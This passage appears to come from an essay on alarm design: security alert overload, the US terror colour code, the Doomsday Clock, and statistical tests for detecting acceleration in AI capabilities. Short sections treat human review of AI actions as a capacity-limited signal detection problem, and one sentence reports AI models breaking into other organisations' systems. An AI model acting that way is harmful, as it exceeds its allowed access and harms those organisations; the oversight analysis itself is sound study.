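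This shifts the overload to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 of them by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and he was still undecided on nine. The false alarm ratio among the reports he examined was therefore at least 56%, although Anthropic gives a true positive rate of 94% for its findings. One project may not be representative, and the two figures may cover different sets of reports.

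### A team that can check 50 alerts a day

Suppose a team receives 500 alerts a day, of which 10 are real. It has time to check 50, and can always tell whether an alert it has checked is real. If the team picks alerts at random, it will find one real danger a day on average and miss nine. The other 450 alerts will join a backlog each day, and after 30 days that backlog would take 270 days to clear.

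The team could instead spend a tenth of the usual time on each alert. That would catch more real dangers than fully checking a random tenth of the alerts if analysts could recognise more than one real danger in ten at a quick look. In practice, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), overloaded analysts skim alerts by severity or suppress whole categories, which creates blind spots.

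Sorting the alerts first is usually better. The table below assumes that software scores each alert and that the team checks the highest-scoring ones.

| How the team chooses | Alerts checked per day | Real dangers found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 | 1 |
| By score, with a d′ of 1.5 | 50 | about 5.6 |
| By score, with a d′ of 1.5 and twice the staff | 100 | about 7.3 |
| By score, with a d′ of 3 | 50 | about 9.5 |

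Limited time also changes the best threshold. If a miss is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary check, the team should ideally check every alert with more than about a 1% chance of being real. With a d′ of 1.5, that means about 200 alerts a day. A team with time for only 50 can check only those with more than about a 5% chance. Each false alarm it checks then takes the place of another alert that might have been real.

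This example assumes that the fiftieth check is as careful as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the workload grows. In the simulation, sending every AI action for review let more danger through than sending only some, though Turan assumed the fatigue curve.

### Human oversight as signal detection

People who oversee AI face a similar problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather evidence until they have enough to justify intervening. The evidence has to be available, and overseers have to notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and means to intervene.

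Gaube and colleagues' framework suggests that an extra alert can make important evidence harder to notice, even though it makes more evidence available. They recommend prioritising alerts to keep the amount of information manageable, and giving overseers feedback on past outcomes, which also helped the students with the better adviser. They do not say how many alerts an overseer should get.

An organisation could therefore limit alerts to the number its staff can check properly. But if it only raises the alert threshold, it will miss more real dangers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer in advance. If alerts exceed that maximum, the organisation should slow the AI agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It should also mix known failures into the real cases to estimate what share of failures reviewers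 catch, which is otherwise hard to measure for rare dangers.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security flags works similarly, because if staff fall behind, the AI's work stops rather than continuing unchecked. But 500 flags a day could take up to 250 hours of staff time, so the company would have a strong reason to improve its detector and would also be tempted to raise the threshold.

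## Two permanent alarms: the US terror color code and the Doomsday Clock

Some public alarms stay on for years, unlike a bedside monitor that a nurse can silence or a security alert that an analyst can close. From 2002 to 2011, the US government told Americans every day that the risk of a terrorist attack was at least "elevated". The Doomsday Clock, on which midnight means global catastrophe, has been set at less than two minutes to midnight since 2020.

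An alarm that is always on has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger, and people get used to it. They can still learn something when the alarm first sounds or its level changes, if they know what the change means.

### Five colours, two of them never used

In the months after the September 11, 2001 attacks, American officials issued a string of vague warnings. *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) recounts that California's governor claimed terrorists were plotting to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge, and that one FBI warning kept 18,000 police agencies on high alert for over two months. The public had no baseline for comparing one week's danger with the next. In March 2002 Tom Ridge, the White House's homeland security adviser, announced the Homeland Security Advisory System, which was supposed to provide one. Green meant a low risk of attack,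 blue general, yellow significant, orange high and red severe.

The idea for the terror colour code came partly from the colour ratings for forest fire danger. Those ratings depend on measurable conditions, such as the weather, and come down after rain. The government published no criteria for its terrorism levels, so nobody outside it could check whether a level was right. Each colour also combined the probability of an attack with its severity, so orange could mean a likely small attack or an unlikely large one.

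Officials started at yellow and never went lower. They raised the whole country to orange five times and parts of it three times.

| Dates | Who was at orange | Days | What officials cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 10–24, 2002 | Whole country | 15 | First anniversary of the September 11 attacks |
| February 7–27, 2003 | Whole country | 21 | Possible attacks on hotels and apartment buildings |
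| March 17 – April 16, 2003 | Whole country | 31 | Start of the Iraq war |
| May 20–30, 2003 | Whole country | 11 | Bombings in Riyadh and Casablanca |
| December 21, 2003 – January 9, 2004 | Whole country | 20 | Reports of large attacks around the holidays |
| August 1 – November 10, 2004 | Financial firms in New York, New Jersey and Washington | 102 | Possible car or truck bombs at named buildings |
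| July 7 – August 12, 2005 | Mass transit | 37 | Bombings in London |
| August 10, 2006 – April 27, 2011 | Air travel | about 1,720 | A plot to blow up transatlantic airliners |

They used red only once, for flights from Britain to the United States over a few days in August 2006.

The five national alerts covered 98 of the system's roughly 3,330 days, or just under 3%. A level that seldom changes can still be useful if it reassures people, as a smoke alarm's silence does. But the colour code's default level was itself a warning, so the government never used it to tell Americans that things were normal.

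Air travellers were worse off, with the alert for flights at orange for more than four and a half years. It had been in force for over three years when a passenger tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. The alert was technically a hit, but it gave nobody a reason to be more careful that day than on any of the previous thousand days.

In November 2002 the city of Columbus, Georgia, made people pass through metal detectors before a protest, and later defended the searches partly by pointing to the yellow alert. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2004. The country had been at yellow for most of two and a half years and might never leave it, so the judges could not treat yellow as an exceptional condition that justified limiting people's rights.

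Grossman counts 16 changes to the threat level up to August 2006, after which officials stopped changing it. Keeping the country at yellow dulled the public's sense of danger, but lowering the level would have exposed officials to blame if an attack followed.

### Why those who had to pay stopped listening

In 2007, the Stanford researchers Shapiro and Cohen argued that the system had failed because its designers took the public's trust for granted. Federal officials could not order states, cities or companies to protect themselves during an alert, so they had to convince them that the precautions were worth the expense. They could do this either by sharing the evidence or by earning enough trust to be believed without it. They shared little evidence and had no way to regain trust once they had lost it.

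Shapiro and Cohen set out the problem using Bayes' rule. A power company or a city police chief cares about the chance of being hit, which is the chance of an attack anywhere, given the alert, divided by the number of equally likely targets that the alert covers:

P(hit | alert) = P(attack | alert) / N

Suppose an alert raises the chance of an attack somewhere to 20%. If it covers 1,000 targets, each faces a risk of 0.02%, and a precaution that costs 1% of the possible loss isn't worth taking at any of them. If officials narrow the alert to ten buildings, the risk to each is 2%, and the precaution is worth taking at all ten. But a building manager who thinks officials raise alerts for no good reason will put the chance of an attack far below 20%, and may skip the precaution even when the alert is narrow.

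Narrow alerts also have drawbacks. They may reveal how the government got its information, and people outside the warned area may relax just as the terrorists look for an easier target. The group that bombed Bali in 2002 had first considered the American embassy in Jakarta, but found it too well protected. Shapiro and Cohen therefore thought it better to build trust than to rely on publishing details.

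The early alerts were neither trusted nor detailed. The notice issued with the orange alert of May 2003 listed nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, bridges, subways and banks among the possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. In a survey for a congressional panel, 60% to 80% of state and local organisations wanted more specific information about the type, place and time of a threat.

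The original, more sensible plan was for agencies and local officials to spend a year working out what they would do at each level. The White House would then adjust the levels to get the responses it wanted. But the agencies and localities had more urgent work and never wrote the plans, so Washington could not predict what an alert would do. In national exercises, one state decided to guard its bankruptcy courts because it expected a red alert to cause foreclosures and angry farmers. A major city planned to evacuate into a neighbouring state, whose own plan for a red alert included closing the highways.

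Officials also moved the level for reasons other than the threat. In February 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, they lowered it from orange to yellow so that they could raise it again when the war began without going to red. That September, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decided to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack. It broke this rule in July 2005 when it raised mass transit to orange after the London bombings, although its secretary said there was no specific, credible information about an attack in the United States. A month later, it lowered the level because there was no specific threat.

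### Suspicion of politics

By August 2004, three months before a presidential election, 38% of likely voters believed that the government might be using the alerts for political reasons. They had grounds for suspicion, since research that Shapiro and Cohen cite found that President Bush's approval rating rose by about 3 percentage points after terrorism warnings, and that approval of his handling of the economy rose too. This shows that alerts helped the president, but not that anyone raised one for that purpose.

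Tom Ridge, the first head of DHS, later provided some evidence of pressure to raise the alert level. In 2005, after leaving office, he recalled that other officials had sometimes been aggressive about raising it, and that his department had replied, "For that?" In his 2009 memoir, *The Test of Our Times*, he alleged that senior figures including Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Attorney General John Ashcroft had pressed him to raise the alert on the eve of the 2004 election. Ridge refused, and wrote that the episode confirmed his plans to leave government.

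If this account is right, the system withstood political pressure when it mattered most. But voters could not have known that in 2004. With no published criteria, they could not tell an honest alert, or an honest refusal to lower the level, from a political one. The partial alert for financial firms was in force throughout the last three months of the campaign and ended eight days after the vote. The timing might have been innocent, but DHS had no rule to cite in its defence.

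Shapiro and Cohen proposed that the government agree with cities and companies beforehand on what each would do in an alert, and on what kind of intelligence would justify asking for it. More disruptive measures would require stronger evidence. A chemical plant asked to double its guards could then infer how serious the threat was without seeing any secrets. People tend to comply more readily with an authority whose procedures they consider fair, and Shapiro and Cohen hoped this would make up for the evidence the government couldn't share. Nobody had tested the idea on terrorism alerts, and the negotiations would have been expensive. AI companies that publish in advance which test results would trigger stricter safeguards are doing something similar, though they mostly set the terms themselves.

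### An alarm with an end date

In July 2009 Janet Napolitano, President Obama's homeland security secretary, appointed a task force to review the colours. The task force found that the public was indifferent at best and distrustful at worst, according to the findings reproduced by Security Debrief. Its members split evenly on whether to keep the colours, but agreed that the level went up much more easily than it came down. They recommended that any raised level drop back automatically within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it, and that officials tell the public after each alert what had become of the threat.

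The task force judged the system more favourably than Shapiro and Cohen had. It thought the levels had worked reasonably well for governments and companies, which had used them to write detailed security plans. Shapiro and Cohen had also credited the system with giving officials a common language, but reported that many localities had stopped responding to it. Both views may be right, since emergency planners can use the levels in their plans without believing the level Washington announces.

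In April 2011 Napolitano replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System. It had only two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and impending. Each alert would describe the threat as precisely as possible and suggest what people could do. It would expire after two weeks unless DHS renewed it.

These changes dealt with most of the complaints about the colours, but four years later, when Grossman finished her thesis, DHS had not issued a single alert. The system's Facebook page had over 32,000 followers and no posts. Yet the authorities foiled more than 20 plots in the system's first year, and in 2014 White House officials warned through other channels that the Islamic State might attack the United States.

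David Heyman, one of the new system's main architects, told Grossman that this silence was a sign of success, because the government had become so good at warning the right people directly that it would rarely need a public alert. Caryn Wagner, a former head of intelligence at DHS, thought the people who wrote the rules had not understood how intelligence works. The rules do seem to have set the threshold where a public alert is least useful. Once officials know enough about a plot to call it specific and credible, they can often arrest the plotters, and an announcement might help them escape. The public could be more help when officials know less, but under the rules officials could not issue an alert at that stage.

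### How the standing alarm came back

In December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, California, DHS started issuing a second kind of notice, called a "bulletin." According to Sacramento Ready's county guide, *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*, bulletins cover current developments and general trends. They let officials warn the public without a specific plot, but they also brought back the permanent warning. On a version of its *National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* page archived in 2020, DHS tells Americans that they "should always be aware of the heightened risk" of an attack, wording that doesn't distinguish periods of higher risk from normal ones.

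The end dates did not prevent this at first, because DHS could replace one bulletin with another. Security Magazine describes the seventh bulletin since January 2021, which warned of a "continued heightened threat environment" and replaced one that was about to expire. DHS later let a bulletin lapse. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025), there was none between November 24, 2023 and June 22, 2025, when DHS issued one after American strikes on Iran. In its announcement, DHS (2025) said there were "no specific credible threats against the homeland". The bulletin itself, DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025), was set to expire on September 22, and no replacement followed.

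DHS's next silence, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, was harder to defend. In the HSToday opinion piece *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), a former intelligence official asked why DHS had said nothing when the risk was at least as high as in the previous June. A notice on the advisory website attributed the silence to a lapse in federal funding. In Salon's *DHS funding lapse fuels fear of domestic attacks* (2026), Javed Ali, formerly of DHS and the FBI, doubted this explanation because the department's intelligence office should still have been operating.

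Jao, Hesson and Bose (2026) reported that the White House had held back a separate bulletin meant for state and local police. An official told them that the administration wanted to check the bulletin's accuracy, and that the draft was poorly written and offered too little insight. Such a review might be reasonable, since vague warnings had ruined the colour code. But people who already suspect political motives will see them whether the government issues a warning or withholds it.

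By mid-March the government had still issued no public advisory, despite an attack on a Michigan synagogue and a shooting at a Virginia college. Its silence evidently had not reassured voters, 77% of whom thought a terrorist attack in response to the war was likely, according to a poll cited in The Independent's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026). Some warnings leaked to the public anyway. After reporters obtained a law enforcement memo about the threat from Iran, a White House spokeswoman told them not to "irresponsibly sow fear" with documents that might lack context (Al-Monitor, 2026).

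Before the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, the public again heard of the danger from a spokesperson and a bulletin that journalists had seen. After 24 years and two warning systems, the DHS spokesperson quoted in ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) still described "a heightened and increasingly complex terrorism threat environment".

### Who sets the Doomsday Clock

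The Doomsday Clock is older than the color code and requires less of its audience. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the magazine *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the Clock for the magazine's cover in 1947. The editor set the Clock until 1973, and a board of experts has set it since. The board now announces its decision each January and publishes its reasons, but it uses no formula.

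| Year | Time to midnight | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First setting |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet tests of hydrogen bombs |
| 1962 | 7 minutes | Cuban missile crisis |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions, including with North Korea |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | First setting in seconds |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Russia's war in Ukraine |
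| 2025 | 89 seconds | |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Closest to midnight so far |

The Clock originally stood for the danger of nuclear war. The board later added climate change and "disruptive technologies", and by 2020 its statement included concerns about AI in weapons and military command. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists the main reasons for the latest move, including the imminent end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, conflicts between nuclear-armed states, lack of progress on climate change, the rise of autocracies and the spread of false information by AI.

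The technology section of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) presents AI largely as something that makes other dangers worse. Some researchers fear that people will use it to design new pathogens. Armed forces are adopting it for command and control, and even if a human always makes the final decision to use nuclear weapons, that person might depend too heavily on a system nobody fully understands. The Bulletin's board also worries that AI-generated falsehoods will make it harder for societies to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and it criticises the US government for revoking an earlier order on AI safety. The section does not discuss AI escaping human control, which Coxon and Hubinger warned about in September.

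The setting has not changed since. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) issue page still shows 85 seconds, and according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026), the next announcement is expected in January 2027. Meanwhile, AI models have broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI has classified a model as Critical for the first time. An annual alarm cannot keep up with events like these, and the Clock could not keep up in 1962 either. The Canadian writer Angus (2026) points out in *85 Seconds to Disaster* that the Clock stood at seven minutes during the Cuban missile crisis, which began and ended too quickly for the magazine to react.

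### What a second on the Clock means

The main objection to the Clock is that its settings do not correspond to any stated probability. If risk were inversely proportional to the time left, 85 seconds would mean the world is about five times as dangerous as it was during the missile crisis and 12 times as dangerous as in 1991. The board makes no such claim, but it offers no other way to convert seconds into risk. Nobody can therefore tell whether the latest four-second move was too large or too small, or check the Clock's record as they could a weather forecaster's.

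The Clock's single hand also represents several dangers. If the risk of nuclear war halved while the risk from AI doubled, the hand might stay where it was, and anyone who looked only at the Clock would miss both changes. The figure of 85 seconds doesn't help a government decide how strictly to regulate AI, though the statement published with it might.

The board is also running out of room to move the hand forward. In 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, the magazine's editor moved it forward by four minutes, but less than a minute and a half now remains. At four seconds a year, the hand would reach midnight in about 21 years. If the board instead cut the remaining time by about 4.5% each year, the hand would never reach midnight, but after 20 years it would stand at 34 seconds to midnight, and each annual move would be about a second and a half. The switch from minutes to seconds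 in 2020 was an early sign of this problem. The board could move the hand back, but it last did so in 2010.

Alexandra Bell, who runs the Bulletin, calls the Clock a metaphor for the amount of danger and "also a call to action". The organisation sees the Clock's purpose as getting people to press their governments for change. This answers part of the objection, because a call to action needs no probability attached. But the two roles conflict, because if the board chooses a setting partly for its effect on the public, that setting is weaker evidence of how dangerous the world is. People should also judge a call to action by whether anyone acts on it.

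### Did either alarm change what people did?

The colour code had some effect at first. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, worked 12-hour shifts during the first orange alert in September 2002, but took no comparable steps for later ones. Utah raised its own alert level that first time but stayed at yellow for later alerts, citing a lack of specific information. Shapiro and Cohen's evidence for this decline is mostly a few such cases and interviews, so it doesn't show how common the decline was. We would expect reasonable people to respond less over time, though, since by mid-2007 none of the eight orange alerts had ended with the break-up of a terrorist cell.

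The public noticed the colours but did little about them. In March 2003, 73% of Americans could name the current level. In polls that year, 57% thought the system provided useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routines because of it. The people who did respond were not always those the government had in mind. A 2009 study in the *American Journal of Public Health* found that people with mental illness or disabilities, members of several ethnic minorities and non-citizens were more likely to believe the level was higher than it was, and to worry and change their behaviour as a result.

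Direct orders seem to have mattered more than colours. When DHS raised the alert to red for flights from Britain in August 2006, passengers had to follow new rules on carrying liquids whether or not they knew the level. Over the next few days, New York's five main newspapers printed 24 stories containing the words "terror" and "alert", and only six of those stories mentioned the colour system. The limits on liquids stayed in place for years and did not depend on anyone's trust in the alarm.

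Evidence about the Clock is harder to interpret. The board moved it to its furthest point from midnight because the United States and the Soviet Union had just agreed to reduce their nuclear weapons, so that setting doesn't show whether the Clock influences governments. The annual announcement attracts news coverage, but that attention may not lead to anything else. Researchers could test whether it does by showing the Clock to only some readers of the board's statement and comparing what the two groups do next.

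The two alarms failed differently because they required different responses. Each orange alert cost cities money, so mayors and police chiefs had reason to question it, and when they got no good answer they stopped complying. Officials could see this happening, and they narrowed the alerts, then stopped changing the level, and finally replaced the system. The Clock requires almost nothing of its audience. By the cost-loss rule, such an alarm is justified at almost any probability of disaster, which is why it can stay on for decades. But nobody has much reason to complain if it stops being informative, so the Bulletin gets little of the pressure that forced DHS to change.

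OpenAI's notice about Astra meant an expensive delay, and because the company had published the standard it was applying, further tests could settle the question within weeks. Hubinger's 10% estimate is closer to the Doomsday Clock, because although it states a probability, it is mainly a call for attention.

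## Telling a real change in AI progress from noise

Every time a company releases a model, people who track AI can check whether progress has sped up. Checking so often makes a false alarm likely. Suppose an analyst compares each new result with the trend, using a test that reports a change 5% of the time when there is none. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, added models to its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026. Fifteen independent tests, one for each date, would have a 54% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

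If each new test uses all the data collected so far, the tests share data and the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly. It is about 19% after ten tests and 25% after 20, but it approaches 100% if the testing continues indefinitely. Someone who watches a series therefore needs a different kind of threshold from someone who makes a single decision.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR pays professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

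METR reported in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models, then about an hour, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

How recent this change is depends on the baseline. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and recalculated the trend.

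| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 162–223 |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 129–211 |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 107–161 |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | not given |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | not given |

A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is far outside the range for the whole period since 2019, so progress has sped up compared with the long-run trend. But it is just inside the range for the revised tasks since 2023, and the estimates since 2024 were already as fast or faster. Most of the acceleration had therefore happened before 2026. There were signs of it in August 2025, when *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024.

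### Three ways to watch a series

The British statistician E. S. Page published a method in 1954 for factories that regularly sampled their products. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from the norm, so several mildly high readings can set off an alarm that none of them would set off alone. Let x be the latest reading, in standard deviations above its expected value. Then:

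S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold, h. Subtracting k each time keeps ordinary noise from piling up, and replacing negative totals with zero prevents a long quiet period from hiding a later change. Analysts usually set k at half the shift they want to detect. A two-sided CUSUM adds a second sum, with the signs reversed, to detect a slowdown.

The time horizon grows by about 0.43 doublings a quarter if it doubles every seven months, and by about 0.83 if it doubles every 3.6 months. If the quarterly noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings, this speed-up shifts the average reading by one standard deviation, so k should be 0.5. The table below shows eight invented quarters after such a change, with h set at 4.

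| Quarter | Growth, in doublings | x | CUSUM | Probability that the rate has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 7% |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.39 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.15 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 68% |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 83% |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 84% |
| 8 | 1.11 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 95% |

None of these readings would be significant at the 5% level on its own, which requires a departure of 1.96 standard deviations. But the CUSUM passes 4 in the eighth quarter.

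The last column comes from a Bayesian rule that the Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev published in 1963. It assumes a fixed chance that the change will happen in any given period, here 5% a quarter. If p is the previous probability that the rate has changed, the analyst first allows for a change this quarter:

p* = p + (1 − p) × 0.05

The analyst then multiplies the odds, p*/(1 − p*), by the likelihood ratio of the new reading, as in signal detection theory. In the first quarter, p* is 5% and the reading is 1.35 times as likely at the new rate as at the old one, so the updated probability is 7%.

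Under Shiryaev's rule, the alarm sounds when this probability reaches a threshold that depends on how harmful a false alarm is relative to each further period of delay. Shiryaev proved that, if the assumptions hold, no other rule has a shorter average delay for the same chance of a false alarm. A company willing to act at 50% would have acted in the fourth quarter, a year before the CUSUM alarm. However, the result depends on the assumed chance of a change in each quarter. A company that assumed 1% would have calculated a probability of only 17% in the fourth quarter and 74% in the eighth.

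Shiryaev's rule requires the analyst to specify the new rate of progress in advance, and Page's requires at least a size of shift to look for. Bayesian online changepoint detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay introduced in 2007, can estimate the new rate from the data. It assigns a probability to every possible "run length", the number of readings since the last change. For each run length, the method predicts the next reading from those in the run, and run lengths that gave good predictions gain probability. With each new reading, the run length either grows by one or, if the rate has changed, returns to zero.

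The method gives a probability for each possible date of the last change, and it can find several changes in one series. But it has to estimate each new rate from the few readings since the change, so with eight quarters of data, the results would depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

### What a two-year delay means

Two figures describe how well such a rule performs: the average time between false alarms and the average delay in detecting a real change. Standard tables for a two-sided CUSUM with k at 0.5 show how they trade off when the shift is one standard deviation. The last column adds how much the time horizon would grow during the delay if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months.

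| h | Average time between false alarms | Average detection delay | Growth in the time horizon during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 quarters (5 years) | 13 months | 13-fold |
| 3 | 59 quarters (15 years) | 19 months | 40-fold |
| 4 | 168 quarters (42 years) | 25 months | 130-fold |
| 5 | 465 quarters (116 years) | 31 months | 400-fold |

Raising h by 1 adds about half a year of delay but makes false alarms about three times rarer. With h at 4, a horizon of one hour would grow to about 130 hours, or more than three working weeks, by the time the alarm sounded, compared with only 12 hours at the old rate. The horizon actually rose from about one hour to 27 in 20 months, which is less than the average delay with h at 4, though METR changed its tasks during that period.

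One false alarm in 42 years is far too cautious a standard for an institute that would respond to an alarm by running a few more tests, though it might suit a factory that has to stop its production line each time. Under the cost-loss rule, such an institute should accept a false alarm every five years to learn of a real change a year sooner. An institute that cares only about speed-ups can also drop the second sum, which shortens the delay to about seven quarters while keeping the rate at one false alarm in 42 years.

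### Tests for acceleration

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has looked for a change in the pace of AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It compared a single straight line fitted to their scores with two lines that met at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break.

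The best estimate of when progress sped up was April 8, 2024. The record rose by about 8.3 points a year before that date and by about 15.5 after it. The 90% range was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size of the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons put the speed-up in October 2024.

The data were 5.7 times as likely under two lines as under one (a Bayes factor of 5.7). That should have raised a 50% prior probability of a break to 85%, and a 20% prior to 59%. This is moderate evidence, from data that ended about 20 months after the estimated break. That delay is close to what one would expect from the CUSUM tables.

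The test did not consider a smooth acceleration, although Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight curves, including some that steepen continuously. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated both steps.

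Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. The best fit to those three was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. It also describes its method of ranking the curves as approximate.

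The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in trend reliably. The measures that did show acceleration cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

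METR later examined progress inside Anthropic, using the company's own version of the index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9 estimate. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR cautioned that the estimate could be inflated if models were overfitted to the benchmarks or if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in earlier years. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's broader conclusion that progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

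### Why the data are hard to read

The assumed noise of 0.4 doublings was realistic for the models of early 2025. METR's range for OpenAI's o3, from 74 to 201 minutes, implies a standard deviation of about 0.37 doublings. But the ranges widened as models began to solve nearly all the tasks. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. If the quarterly noise were 0.8 doublings, the CUSUM with h at 4 would take about 27 quarters, or more than six years, to detect the same speed-up.

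That is probably too pessimistic. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an error in the tasks affects them all and partly cancels out when METR compares them. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the ranges for the horizons by 14% but changed the doubling times by less than 10%. An error that doubles every horizon doesn't change the growth rate, but one that grows with task length would, and this could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to faster workers.

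Changes to the test can also look like changes in AI. When METR revised its tasks, its time horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, though no model had improved. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which is nearly as much as the difference between three months of fast progress and three months of slow progress.

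Equal steps on the graph may not be equally hard either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models passed through the easy stretch between early 2023 and late 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration in that period may come from the scale. The scale can't explain why progress stayed fast afterwards, on harder tasks.

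Companies choose when to release their models, and METR does not measure all of them. If a company holds a model back for six months, the public record shows a flat stretch followed by a jump. A burst of releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI also estimated scores for the days between releases. A jump sets off the CUSUM even if growth returns to normal the next quarter. In the worked example, one extra gain of two doublings is five standard deviations, which is enough to push S past 4 at once.

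It matters whether AI progress jumped once or became faster, because a faster rate compounds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when the company introduced its Mythos models. Mowshowitz argues that adding unreleased models rules out that explanation and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well.

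dprkay also suspects that some of the internal models are versions of public ones, built on the same initial training. Points like these do not provide independent evidence. If the errors of four models have a correlation of 0.5, together they are worth only about 1.6 independent models.

Analysts can also mislead themselves by choosing where to look for a break. Anthropic's test, which *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, splits the trend at an earlier AI model and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If someone picks that model because the graph seems to bend there, the ratio tends to exaggerate the bend. Epoch AI's search of 5,000 dates avoids an arbitrary choice, but it gives a two-line fit many chances to match noise. Its statistical penalty counts the date as one extra parameter, which may be too little to offset the number of dates tried.

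### Making a break easier to detect

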